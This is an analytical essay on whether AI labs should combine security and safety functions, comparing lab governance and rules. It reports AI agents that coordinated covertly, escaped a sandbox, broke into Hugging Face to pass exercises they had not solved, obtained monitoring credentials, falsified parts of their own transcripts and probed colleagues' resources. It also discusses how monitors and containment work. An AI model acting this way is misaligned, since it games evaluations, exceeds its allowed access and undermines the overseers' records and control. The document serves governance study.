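# Should AI labs merge security against adversaries with safety against accidents?

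## What do safety and security mean in an AI lab, and what counts as merging them?

AI labs are companies that train large, general-purpose AI models, which can write text and software and carry out long tasks on a computer. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are among the best known. A lab has to guard against people stealing its models, people using them to hurt others (for example, by getting help with a cyberattack), and models doing damage that nobody asked for. Two fields, safety and security, deal with these harms. Qi, Huang and colleagues observed in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) that the two have developed somewhat separately in AI research. People in these fields don't agree on what either word covers, so it helps to define both terms before asking whether a lab should merge them.

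The nuclear industry defines safety and security clearly. The International Nuclear Safety Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), restates the definitions in the IAEA's *The Interface Between Safety and Security at Nuclear Power Plants* (2010). Safety means keeping a plant in proper operating condition, preventing accidents and limiting their consequences. Security means preventing, detecting and responding to theft, sabotage, unauthorised access and other malicious acts. Both have the same purpose, and society presumably accepts the same level of risk for each. They differ in the events that could cause harm. Safety engineers plan for earthquakes, burst pipes, power cuts and operators who follow the wrong procedure, while security staff plan for people who intend to get round whatever protection they find.

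Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, apply the same test to AI. They define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid unintended harmful outcomes, even when its inputs, goals or training data are uncertain, and AI security as its resilience to intentional attacks. To illustrate the difference, they describe Alice sending Bob a text over a noisy line with a checksum, a short number computed from the text. Bob repeats the computation, and if noise has corrupted a letter, his number will almost always differ from hers. But if Eve intercepts the message and changes it, she can compute a new checksum to match. To detect such tampering, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key only she and Bob hold.

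Safety means preventing harm that nobody intended, and security means preventing harm from people who try to steal, sabotage or gain unauthorized access. Labs often use "safety" more loosely, and so start to confuse the two.

### Three risks that do not sort neatly

Weight theft is the unauthorised copying of a model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes weights as the numbers that training adjusts, each setting the strength of a connection in the model's neural network. Weights encode what the model can do, so anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. RAND, an American research institute, argued in 2024 that protecting weights from malicious actors would matter more as models grew more capable.

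Misuse is a person using a model to cause harm. Misalignment is a model pursuing aims or taking actions that its developers and users did not intend. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by who the adversary is, which is the user in misuse and the AI itself in misalignment. Shah and colleagues count a case as misalignment only if the model in some sense knows that it is going against the developer's wishes. If a model running a power grid burns out a line because it did not know the line needed maintenance, they call that a mistake. They expect testing and other standard engineering to deal with most mistakes, and they leave mistakes out of their plan. This would seem a little odd to a nuclear engineer, since the mistake is the one case that fits the classic idea of an accident.

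Weight theft is the easiest of the three to classify. A person means harm, the target belongs to the lab, and everyone calls it security. In *AI Safety Part I*, a Stanford lecture, Stamos (2026) lists model theft under security without comment. But a theft would also create a misuse problem that the lab's misuse team could do nothing about. A lab that runs a model on its own servers can filter inputs and outputs, watch for abuse and cut off a customer. Stamos points out that none of these layers protects a model whose weights are public, and that free tools can strip out such a model's trained refusals in minutes on a consumer graphics chip. A thief with a copy of secret weights would be in the same position as someone who downloaded public ones.

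Misuse is harder to classify. It involves a human adversary, so by the test of intent it belongs with security, but people with "safety" in their job titles usually handle it. Bengio and colleagues define a safe system as one unlikely to cause harm "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions", and they reserve "security" for resistance to technical interference, such as cyberattacks and leaks. Stamos likewise treats safety as the umbrella term. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a Safeguards team that handles misuse.

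Safety and security can also be distinguished by what needs protecting, regardless of whether anyone means harm. For Qi and colleagues, safety typically concerns harm that a system does to the world outside, while security protects the system itself. If a fraudster has a chatbot write scam letters, this view treats the harm as a safety matter because it falls on the victims and not on the chatbot. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its refusals, are then a matter of both safety and security. Critics of jailbreak research say that the bomb-making advice a jailbroken model gives is often too naive to be dangerous. Qi and colleagues reply that the system is supposed to refuse, so getting past the refusal is a security failure even if the advice is useless.

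Misalignment has the opposite problem. No person means any harm, so Lin and colleagues class misaligned objectives as a safety issue, alongside software bugs. But unlike a bug, a misaligned model may look for a way around its containment. After an incident in July 2026, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) warned that without proper safeguards, AI agents can now work around technical controls and take dangerous actions "that no human directed". Shah and colleagues plan for this by treating the model as an "untrusted insider", much as security staff use "insider threat" for harm from someone who already has legitimate access. The defences, access control and monitoring, also come from computer security.

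| Risk | Does a person intend harm? | Where does the harm fall first? | Usual label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight theft | Yes | On the lab's own system | Security |
| Misuse | Yes | On people outside | Safety |
| Misalignment | No, but the model may act as an intruder would | Either | Safety |

The "safety" label covers both misalignment and misuse, and reducing one can increase the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. Roughly, a model that reliably does what people want will do it for bad people too. They think alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle, so the conflict comes from current techniques and isn't inevitable. But a lab still faces this trade-off even if a single "safety" department handles both risks.

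The risks can also occur together. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a malicious outsider to help it copy its own weights out of the lab. They class this as a mixture of misuse and misalignment, but it is also weight theft.

### Why the two disciplines calculate differently

Safety work relies on estimating how often accidental faults will occur. These faults stay fairly stable once engineers have identified them, so with enough records a lab can estimate the frequency of each and spend money where it reduces the expected damage most. Attackers change their methods in response to the defence, so past records are a poor guide to what they will do next. Qi and colleagues point out that a failure that would happen by accident only once in a million times may happen every time if an attacker can trigger it. Security staff therefore try to minimise the largest loss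 an opponent could force on them, whatever the average loss may be.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose three barriers stand between an outsider and a model's weights, and each fails 1 time in 100. If the failures are random and independent, all three fail together with probability

1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000.

Now suppose that the three barriers run on the same software, and that an opponent who probes it has a 1 in 100 chance of finding a flaw common to all of them. That flaw would defeat all three at once, so the chance of a total breach is 1 in 100, ten thousand times higher than before, and the second and third barriers add no protection. The risk may be even greater, because 1 in 100 is only the chance of finding the flaw. An opponent who has found it can use it on every attempt until somebody fixes it.

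Safety engineers also know that barriers can share a cause of failure, as when one flood disables three pumps. Suppose each of three barriers fails 1 time in 100, and 1 in 100 of those failures comes from a cause that disables all three. The chance of losing them together is then already about 1 in 10,000 (1/100 × 1/100, plus roughly one in a million for coincidence). The one-in-a-million figure therefore depends almost entirely on the barriers being independent, which is why Bengio and colleagues include the word "independent" in their definition of defence in depth, the strategy of layering safeguards so that others hold if one fails. Security differs from accident prevention because an adversary looks for the shared flaw, whereas engineers can estimate how often floods happen.

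The contrast between safety and security is not absolute. The IAEA notes that even nuclear safety relies first on expert judgement and operating experience, often with probabilities added; in security, probabilities are hard to apply at all. But the two ways of thinking still lead to different judgements of the same safeguard. If a filter blocks 99% of a model's harmful answers in ordinary use, a safety team may reasonably call it a success because it prevents a lot of accidental harm. A security team may call it broken as soon as one person finds a reliable way past it. Both are right about their own problem, and Qi and colleagues recommend testing such measures separately against accidents and against attackers.

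Misalignment makes it hard to choose between relying on measured failure rates and planning for the worst case. Failure rates from testing are informative if a model goes wrong the way a faulty machine does. But if the model can find gaps in its containment, the worst case is a better guide, and a long record of good behaviour is weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

### Degrees of merging

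People who call for labs to "integrate" safety and security seldom specify who would report to whom. Lin and colleagues want a unified framework for managing risk, with cross-functional teams and integrated incident response. Qi and colleagues want risk management to include both safety and security objectives. A lab could do most of this under almost any organisation chart. Following one dispute through the possible arrangements makes the stakes clearer. Suppose security staff want fewer people to have access to the weights, which Shah and colleagues list as a goal, but researchers looking for signs of misalignment need that access to study the model's inner workings.

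If safety and security are separate functions, each has its own head, budget and rules. The security team cuts the researchers' access, and they find out when their experiments stop running. They can complain to the chief executive, who may not have time to deal with the complaint.

An interface keeps the functions separate but adds rules and shared procedures for checking each other's decisions. Security would have to consult the researchers before the change took effect, and a written procedure would specify who decides if they cannot agree. The IAEA asks for something similar in countries with separate regulators for nuclear safety and nuclear security.

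When both teams report to one executive, they keep their own specialists, but that executive hears both sides of a dispute, decides it, and controls both budgets. The IAEA recommends roughly this arrangement within a nuclear plant, with ultimate responsibility for safety and security in a single management structure.

The most complete merger is a single team that does both jobs. Disputes between safety and security may then never surface, because the people who would have had them share a manager and a set of goals. This could make decisions quicker and better informed, but it could also mean that nobody argues for the option that gets rejected.

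A lab can also merge some of the risks and leave out others. For example, Anthropic announced a research team in 2025 to work on monitoring for both misuse and misalignment. This joins two of the three risks but leaves open who guards the weights.

A board committee can oversee both safety and security while the teams below it remain separate. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as published in April 2025, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. The committee's name includes both functions, but that does not mean the teams have merged. OpenAI (2026) also published one governance framework covering its safety and security practices under Californian and European rules, but a company could write such a document without merging its departments.

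### Three worries about merging

Three worries hang over the closer forms of merger, and each is at bottom a claim about how organisations behave.

Security and safety differ in how they treat secrecy. Security staff work by need-to-know, the rule that people receive sensitive information only if their task requires it, while safety generally improves when people share information openly. The IAEA describes both practices and accepts that each needs exceptions. Openness needs them because a detailed safety analysis of a nuclear plant can also help a saboteur. The fear is that a merged body would apply need-to-know by default, and that researchers, outside experts or other labs would never see information that could have helped them spot a fault.

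Safety also depends on staff reporting their own errors. Many safety specialists favour a "just culture", a policy of not punishing people for honest mistakes they report while still punishing recklessness and malice. A security investigator, however, has to consider that a reported mistake may not have been honest. If safety and security staff read the same reports, an engineer who has left a door or a computer system unsecured may hesitate to report it. But if they use separate reporting systems, each system may receive only part of the information needed to understand an incident.

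The last worry is priority capture, where one mission of a combined organisation takes attention, money or authority from the other. Qi and colleagues warn that conflating safety and security can leave either one neglected. An organisation preoccupied with attackers may skip cheap measures that reduce accidents because a determined opponent could get past them, while one preoccupied with accidents may overlook what a strong opponent could do with the system. As a sign of the second bias, they count 299 uses of "safety" in Meta's 2023 technical report on its Llama 2 model but only five of "security", none about the security of AI systems. These counts are suggestive, but a lab could write such a report while spending generously on guarding its weights. Better evidence would have to come from what happened to the weaker mission in organisations that have put two missions under one chief and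 one budget.

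## Who is responsible for weight theft, misuse and misalignment in AI labs today?

In large AI labs, security staff usually guard the weights, a safety team handles misuse, and researchers work on misalignment. All three groups' work informs the company's decision about whether to keep training a model or release it. Top executives generally make that decision after hearing from internal advisers, and they sometimes answer to a board committee. OpenAI's arrangements are the easiest to trace, because an agreement with two state attorneys general, a trial and a series of incidents in 2026 made much of the detail public.

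### How OpenAI approves a release

OpenAI's main rulebook is its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025. Before a release, staff test the model and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from several parts of the company. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity, or in AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI rates a model "High" if it makes a known danger significantly worse and "Critical" if it could create a new kind of danger.

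If a model reaches High, staff write a second report describing each way the model could lead to severe harm and the measures that should prevent it. The advisory group can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards too weak and suggest other conditions.

OpenAI first brings weight theft, misuse and misalignment together in that safeguards report. It plans separately for malicious users, misaligned models and intruders, but the same advisory group reads all the plans. For a model rated High in biology, OpenAI requires tighter security and, before outside customers get access, safeguards against misuse. For a model rated High in cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against misalignment before using the model widely in-house. A model that can break into computers and work for long stretches on its own might get past the sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments)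 and monitoring software that OpenAI relies on to track every other risk.

OpenAI's leadership can still reject the group's advice, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that the company end this power. Executives are presumably most tempted to overrule a warning when a release is worth the most money. But the group's members are OpenAI leaders themselves and work for the same bosses, so making their vote binding might change less than it seems to.

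The board's Safety and Security Committee is outside that chain of command. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its business became a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose alongside profit. A nonprofit kept some control over it, and the committee belongs to the nonprofit's board. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the restructuring, the committee should in effect have a right of approval over the company's safety and security actions, including the power to halt a release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified at trial in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally requested a delay, that its questions had held up other models, and that nobody had pushed back.

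The committee may struggle to do much more than that. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to support their oversight. In September 2026, everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI has not publicly explained which decisions count as "safety and security", so outsiders can't tell whether the committee could, for example, veto a change in who has access to the weights.

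### Who can stop a training run

OpenAI's rules for stopping a training run are less settled than its rules for blocking a release. Under the Preparedness Framework, the company should halt development of any model that reaches the Critical level until it has specified safeguards for that level. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first such model, which with the right tools could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The framework still contained no safeguards for Critical models, though OpenAI had introduced new ones outside it in August and promised a revision. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI conceded the framework, which mostly dated from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems the company was building.

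Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI improvised these safeguards when it already needed them, and that it restarted its largest training run on 28 August. But the company had first paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models meant for release and put its largest planned run on hold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). So the framework's halt rule had some effect, but the executives who wanted the model also decided what would be enough to resume.

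OpenAI has since moved towards asking for evidence before work continues. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that staff should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. By November, according to *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI required a review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and another before release.

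Staff lower down can also stop a run, and much faster. Under the August rules, software monitors the most capable models as they train and work with tools. If it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams together. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes an immediate halt at that point, but according to OpenAI's own wording, the people on call decide whether the alarm is false and pause the activity themselves.

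This shared alarm is probably where the functions meet most often. OpenAI gives none of the three teams final authority, but the rule favours caution, because if they disagree, nobody has shown the alarm to be false. The monitoring also uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors, which gives researchers short of computing power a reason to resent it.

By November, a central system at OpenAI could cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, but someone still has to give that order. Not For Private Gain recounts that in June, weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, the company's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation involved and advised that stopping it was not necessary.

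### The head of safety and the security chief

Below the top executives, OpenAI has a head of safety systems and a chief information security officer. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, lists both among the officials who can propose changes to it. The security side protects model weights, training data and customer data, using measures such as encryption, detailed logging and a rule that several people must approve access to the weights. The safety side assesses what a model could help a criminal do and whether it might escape human control. OpenAI also has separate response plans for safety incidents and cybersecurity incidents.

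Responsibility for misalignment is less clearly divided. OpenAI lists its defences against insider threats under security. These include screening employees, watching for unusual activity, and running models in sandboxes with restricted outside connections. So safety staff may judge how likely a model is to misbehave, while security staff build the controls that would contain it. If a model gets out, each group could reasonably blame the other.

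In the framework's section on allocating responsibility, OpenAI makes one legal entity, OpenAI OpCo LLC, responsible for compliance in California and another, OpenAI Ireland Limited, responsible for compliance in the European Union. A regulator can learn from this whom to pursue, but an employee can't learn which executive is responsible for the risk of a model escaping.

In July 2026 OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose title became vice president of research and safety. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, citing Wired, also reported that Johannes Heidecke was leaving as head of safety and that Saachi Jain had taken over as interim head of safety systems. By Stan's count, OpenAI had now placed its safety organisation under a research leader twice in less than two years.

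OpenAI's merger joins safety with research under one executive, but not with security. The memo, as reported, did not move the chief information security officer or the protection of weights. The merger therefore offers no direct evidence about combining safety with security, although headlines about OpenAI "merging safety" may suggest it does.

There is a sensible case for the change, because much alignment work consists of altering how a model trains, and safety staff who share a boss with the people doing the training can intervene early. But a safety objection that slows a run now goes first to someone who also has to deliver research progress. The new structure didn't prevent OpenAI from pausing in August, about a month after the reorganisation, but that pause followed a serious and very public incident, when almost any structure would have led OpenAI to pause.

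### The dispute over the Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether models could contribute to catastrophes and designed ways to contain the danger. In December 2025, the company was advertising for a head of preparedness to lead the technical strategy and execution of the Preparedness Framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025).

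In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) repeated the report and added OpenAI's denial the next day. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, "our head of safety". The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

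Neither account disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for particular subjects, such as biological and cyber risk, but they disagree about whether a Preparedness team still exists. Constantin's original article argued that no single team now had a full view of the risks. OpenAI's reply weakens that point a little, since the subject leaders all report to Jain. But Jain also runs other safety work, and she could receive three separate reports without anyone being responsible for assessing how the dangers combine. A model that is only moderately worrying in each subject could be much more worrying overall, for instance if it can both plan a biological attack and break into a laboratory's computers.

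### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Other labs' policies also connect weight theft with misuse. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation research group METR, compares twelve companies' policies as of December 2025. Typically, a company tests a model for dangerous abilities, and a bad result triggers both tighter protection of the weights and stronger safeguards on use. Even if separate departments handle the two, they can depend on the same test, so if the testers miss a dangerous ability, both departments will under-protect the model.

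Misalignment fits this pattern less well, because the danger depends on what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. The companies also differ on whether their policies cover it. In METR's comparison, Google DeepMind has thresholds for misalignment and xAI covers loss of control, while Meta covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy covered weapons, cyber operations and autonomous AI research.

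| Lab | Weight theft | Misuse | Misalignment | Who decides on a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chief information security officer | Head of safety | Head of safety, with research; security contains the model | Leadership, on the advisory group's advice; the board committee can halt a release |
| Anthropic | Security staff | Safeguards team | Alignment researchers | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (2025 policy) |
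| Google DeepMind | In the 2025 policy | In the 2025 policy | In the 2025 policy | Councils of senior staff |
| Meta | In the 2025 policy | In the 2025 policy | Not in the 2025 policy | Company leadership |
| xAI | In the 2025 policy | In the 2025 policy | In the 2025 policy, as loss of control | Company leadership; the policy has no condition for halting development |

Anthropic has come closest to naming one responsible person. Under its 2025 policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer jointly decided whether a model's safeguards and security were good enough to proceed, and informed the board. The officer's remit covered both weight protection and safeguards on use, although the teams doing the work stayed separate. By mid-2026 Anthropic was using version 3.0 of the policy. The Future of Life Institute criticised this version for walking back commitments to pause and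 urged the company to reverse course. A policy with fewer fixed conditions for stopping depends more on the judgement of whoever makes the decision.

Google DeepMind relies on committees. Under its 2025 framework, when a model nears a threshold, staff draw up a response plan for review by bodies such as the company's AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Council. A council can bring together safety and security specialists without putting either group in charge of the other, but it also makes it harder to say who was responsible if a decision turns out badly. xAI's 2025 framework instead provided for a named "risk owner" for each area of danger.

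By METR's count, all five labs had written conditions for halting a release, and all but xAI also had conditions for halting development. Meta, for example, promised to stop developing a model that reached its critical threshold if it could not reduce the risk. These promises hold only if the people in the table's last column are willing to keep them.

### What outside rules require

European rules go furthest in prescribing how companies organise themselves internally. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused. Under that chapter, signatories must allocate responsibility for severe risks at every level of the company. The executives whose work creates a risk, such as a head of research, should be responsible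 for managing it. Someone in senior management should support and monitor them, a board or similar body should oversee the process, and auditors or other assurance staff should tell that body whether the process works.

Companies can fit these roles to their own structure. But the Code presumes that a company has complied if, among other things, the executive who monitors risk has no responsibility for research or products. Under that test, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety could own risks but could not also monitor them. The company might give that job to its chief compliance officer, a post mentioned in the Frontier Governance Framework, or it might argue that another arrangement suits it better. The framework assigns oversight for EU purposes to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary and does not name the executives who fill the other roles.

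The Code focuses on separating the people who build models from the people who check the risk. It doesn't require a company to keep safety and security apart, and one of its examples of a suitable monitor is a vice president for the company's safety and security framework, who would oversee both.

California's SB 53 leaves companies more freedom to decide who is responsible for each risk. The law, as METR quotes it, requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased weights, how it deals with models that might evade oversight, and what internal governance ensures that staff carry out the plan. Theft, misuse and misalignment therefore all belong in the same public document.

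A company that breaks its own framework faces penalties, which gives it a reason to promise little. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI has promised little for this reason. In OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group is responsible for judging whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. In the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to satisfy the law, the group's recommendations merely inform the company's justification for accepting a risk. OpenAI says it still follows both documents, but if it stopped following the older one, the advisory group's role would have weaker legal protection than the rest of the system.

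The newest commitments are in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors about a month before they know the standards. Most of them already have what they call a safety team, so the December deadline may change little unless the January standards specify what information such a team can see and whom it can overrule.

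### Three lines and an internal auditor

The European roles closely resemble the "three lines" model, which banks and many other companies use to divide responsibility for risk. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2023) describes how an AI company could adopt it. The first line is the researchers and product teams who create a risk and have to manage it in their daily work. The second line is specialists in risk, law and compliance, who advise the first line, monitor it and challenge its decisions. The third line is internal auditors, who check whether the other two lines' work is effective and report to the board.

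Schuett argues that this would expose risks that nobody is responsible for, make risk management more effective and give directors a better view of what managers are doing. But the evidence that it works is limited. Many banks had some version of the model before the 2008 financial crisis, and it didn't protect them. People in the checking roles may lack the knowledge or standing to challenge the builders, and builders may take fewer precautions if they think catching mistakes is someone else's job.

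The model separates people by their part in a decision, regardless of the kind of harm they work on. A lab could merge safety and security into a single risk department for theft, misuse and misalignment and still satisfy the model, provided that department was independent of the people building the AI. A lab with separate safety and security departments could fail it if both answered to the head of research.

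The three lines model would also split teams that labs now keep whole. In a safety team, some people train an AI model to refuse dangerous requests, which makes them builders, while others judge whether those refusals are good enough for release. Security teams would be split too, because the engineers who control access to the weights shouldn't be the only people who assess whether the controls work. OpenAI's July reorganisation put a research executive over both the people who make models safer and the people who judge the result, so OpenAI would need an independent checker elsewhere.

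Schuett (2024) argues for one such checker in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*. Internal auditors work for the company but are independent of senior management and report directly to the board, usually through its audit committee. They could find safety procedures that exist only on paper, give directors a more accurate picture of the risk, and serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. At OpenAI they would also partly solve the problem of a part-time committee with no known staff of its own. But an auditor can confirm that staff ran every required test without knowing whether the tests could detect a dangerous model. Few people have both an auditor's training and deep knowledge of AI. Schuett accepts that an audit function may not be enough but calls it an obvious first step.

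OpenAI already has outsiders check some of its security and safety work, but in separate assessments. For security, it undergoes assessments against established standards such as ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. For safety, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, introduced a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce examine model alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Because safety assessors are still developing their standards, a single auditor covering both areas would find it much easier to say that OpenAI had failed on security than on safety.

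## Why might the three risks need one owner?

A failure in one of the three areas, weight theft, misuse and misalignment, often causes a failure in another or makes it much worse. If a lab gives each risk to a different executive, each executive has little reason to spend money on a colleague's risk, so nobody may end up responsible for the connections between the risks. This is the main argument for a single owner, and OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 tests it.

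### How one failure leads to another

The most direct connection is between theft and misuse. The lab's filters and bans don't apply to a stolen copy of a model, and the thief can also remove its safety training, as Thiergart (2025) warned in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights.

The misuse team's work depends on the security team preventing theft of the model's weights. Suppose a lab's safeguards already block 99% of requests for help with cyberattacks, and a foreign government has a 10% chance of stealing the model within a year. The head of the misuse team might ask for money to raise the 99% to 99.9%. If the model is stolen, that improvement won't restrain the thief. The security team might use the money better, but the head of misuse has no reason to offer it to them.

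The lab also could not monitor a stolen copy of the model. If the model tended to go beyond its instructions, the lab's alignment researchers could not see the copy doing so or switch it off.

Security failures can also look like misalignment. Thiergart worried about sabotage of training data and of the model itself, including covert sabotage that is very hard to detect. Someone who tampered with the data could make the model behave in ways the lab never intended. The alignment researchers would probably notice first, and might spend weeks looking for a flaw in their own methods before anyone suspected an intruder.

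A misaligned model, in turn, can act like the untrusted insider that Google DeepMind plans for. Thiergart argued in May 2025 that personnel security, normally the checks an employer makes on its staff, has to cover models as well. A year later, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gave an example. A model that OpenAI had trained for long tasks and put to limited internal use took unwanted actions of kinds that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, added monitoring that followed whole sessions, and then restored limited access.

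OpenAI tested the new monitoring by replaying some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The monitoring caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be of low severity. In one of the missed cases, the model noticed that a computing resource had disappeared, started looking through others, and tried and failed to get into some that belonged to other employees, "without a good reason". If a person had done this, a security team would probably have wanted to talk to them. Whether the case counts as minor depends partly on whether the grader sees the model as a faulty tool or as a colleague with access to company systems.

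Misalignment can also make theft easier. According to OpenAI's technical report, during the July 2026 incident the company's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own using software tools) obtained credentials for its security monitoring tool and may have exposed a small part of its internal systems to the public internet. A human thief could have used either opening. The people who guard against spies therefore have an interest in how well alignment research goes, much as the Triton attack of 2017 gave safety engineers at industrial plants an interest in computer security.

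Misalignment also affects which weights most need guarding. The model mainly responsible for the July incident was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a security team that considered only commercial value might have given it fairly low priority for protection. After the incident, OpenAI moved the saved copies of that model family into restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. It had reported that all work with the family was shut down by 23 July, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more little-used copy. Both a thief and a misaligned model benefit when a lab loses track of a copy.

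### The same locks and most of the same logs

These connections help explain why plans against spies and plans against misaligned models include similar defences. In its technical report, OpenAI recommends giving each user and program only the access it needs, separating systems, and checking identities strictly. Security staff have long recommended all of this against human attackers, and OpenAI considers it just as important against agents. The company also wants several independent controls for each purpose, because groups of agents can search for gaps quickly and thoroughly.

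Logs are also useful against both, since a record of who opened which file may expose a spy or show that an agent has gone outside its task. But the overlap is incomplete. Security tools mostly monitor what programs do on a network. A lab can also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while it works, whereas human intruders rarely leave a similar record.

Those records are useful only if the model can't change them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside study of the July incident, estimated that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it assessed, always on a small scale. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two findings may concern different records. Either way, alignment researchers need logs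 that a capable model can't alter, and would normally turn to security engineers to build them.

### What OpenAI's staff knew before the Hugging Face breach

The July incident began with an attempt to measure the risk of misuse. OpenAI wanted to know how capable its models were at hacking so it could decide what safeguards they needed before release. It gave them a difficult set of exercises called ExploitGym and switched off the filters that would normally block such work, because the filters would have kept the test from measuring the models' full ability. The company relied on its sealed-off computing environment to contain the models. Switching off the filters was a reasonable decision about misuse, but it increased the danger from misalignment and made the company more dependent on its security controls.

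OpenAI later tried to measure that difference. When it ran similar tests with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT customers, it found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

METR found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had worked out how to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how to get passing marks on exercises they had not properly solved.

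OpenAI's staff had several chances to notice that something was wrong. In late May, more than six weeks before the breach, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and some cases of forbidden internet access. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a critical commentary, called this disclosure "a doozy". People inside the company had seen two of the main elements of the July attack with plenty of time left to act.

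On 27 June a security monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using an internal software service as a message board. The staff on call still advised that the run did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* counts this among several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The advice may have seemed sensible at the time, because the exercise was about hacking, the alarm was for apparent hacking, and the responders had found an explanation.

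Late on 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the software service and it went down. Staff opened a security incident the next day and found that someone had gained administrator-level control. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the service and reported a flaw to the company that makes the software. This was a fairly quick response to a break-in. But the leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' contact with one another mattered. They repaired the damage without realising that the agents were likely to try again. The rebuild also happened to wipe the message board.

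OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. By the next day, its agents had regained internet access, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a worried customer, whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. OpenAI's own tools detected suspicious activity on 19 July. On 20 July, its investigators found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and the company said so publicly on 21 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, emphasised that OpenAI had gone about a week without knowing what its agents had done.

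What happened at OpenAI seems like a good argument for one owner. Some people there knew that agents were communicating and getting out, while other people managed the response on 5 July without knowing this. An executive who received reports from both groups might have connected the reports and kept the evaluations off.

Most of this organisational history comes from OpenAI alone, though. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at the company and received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. Their study did not cover OpenAI's investigation or its planned remedies, and they did not see the company's technical report before publication. They can therefore tell us a lot about what the agents did, but little about how people communicated about it.

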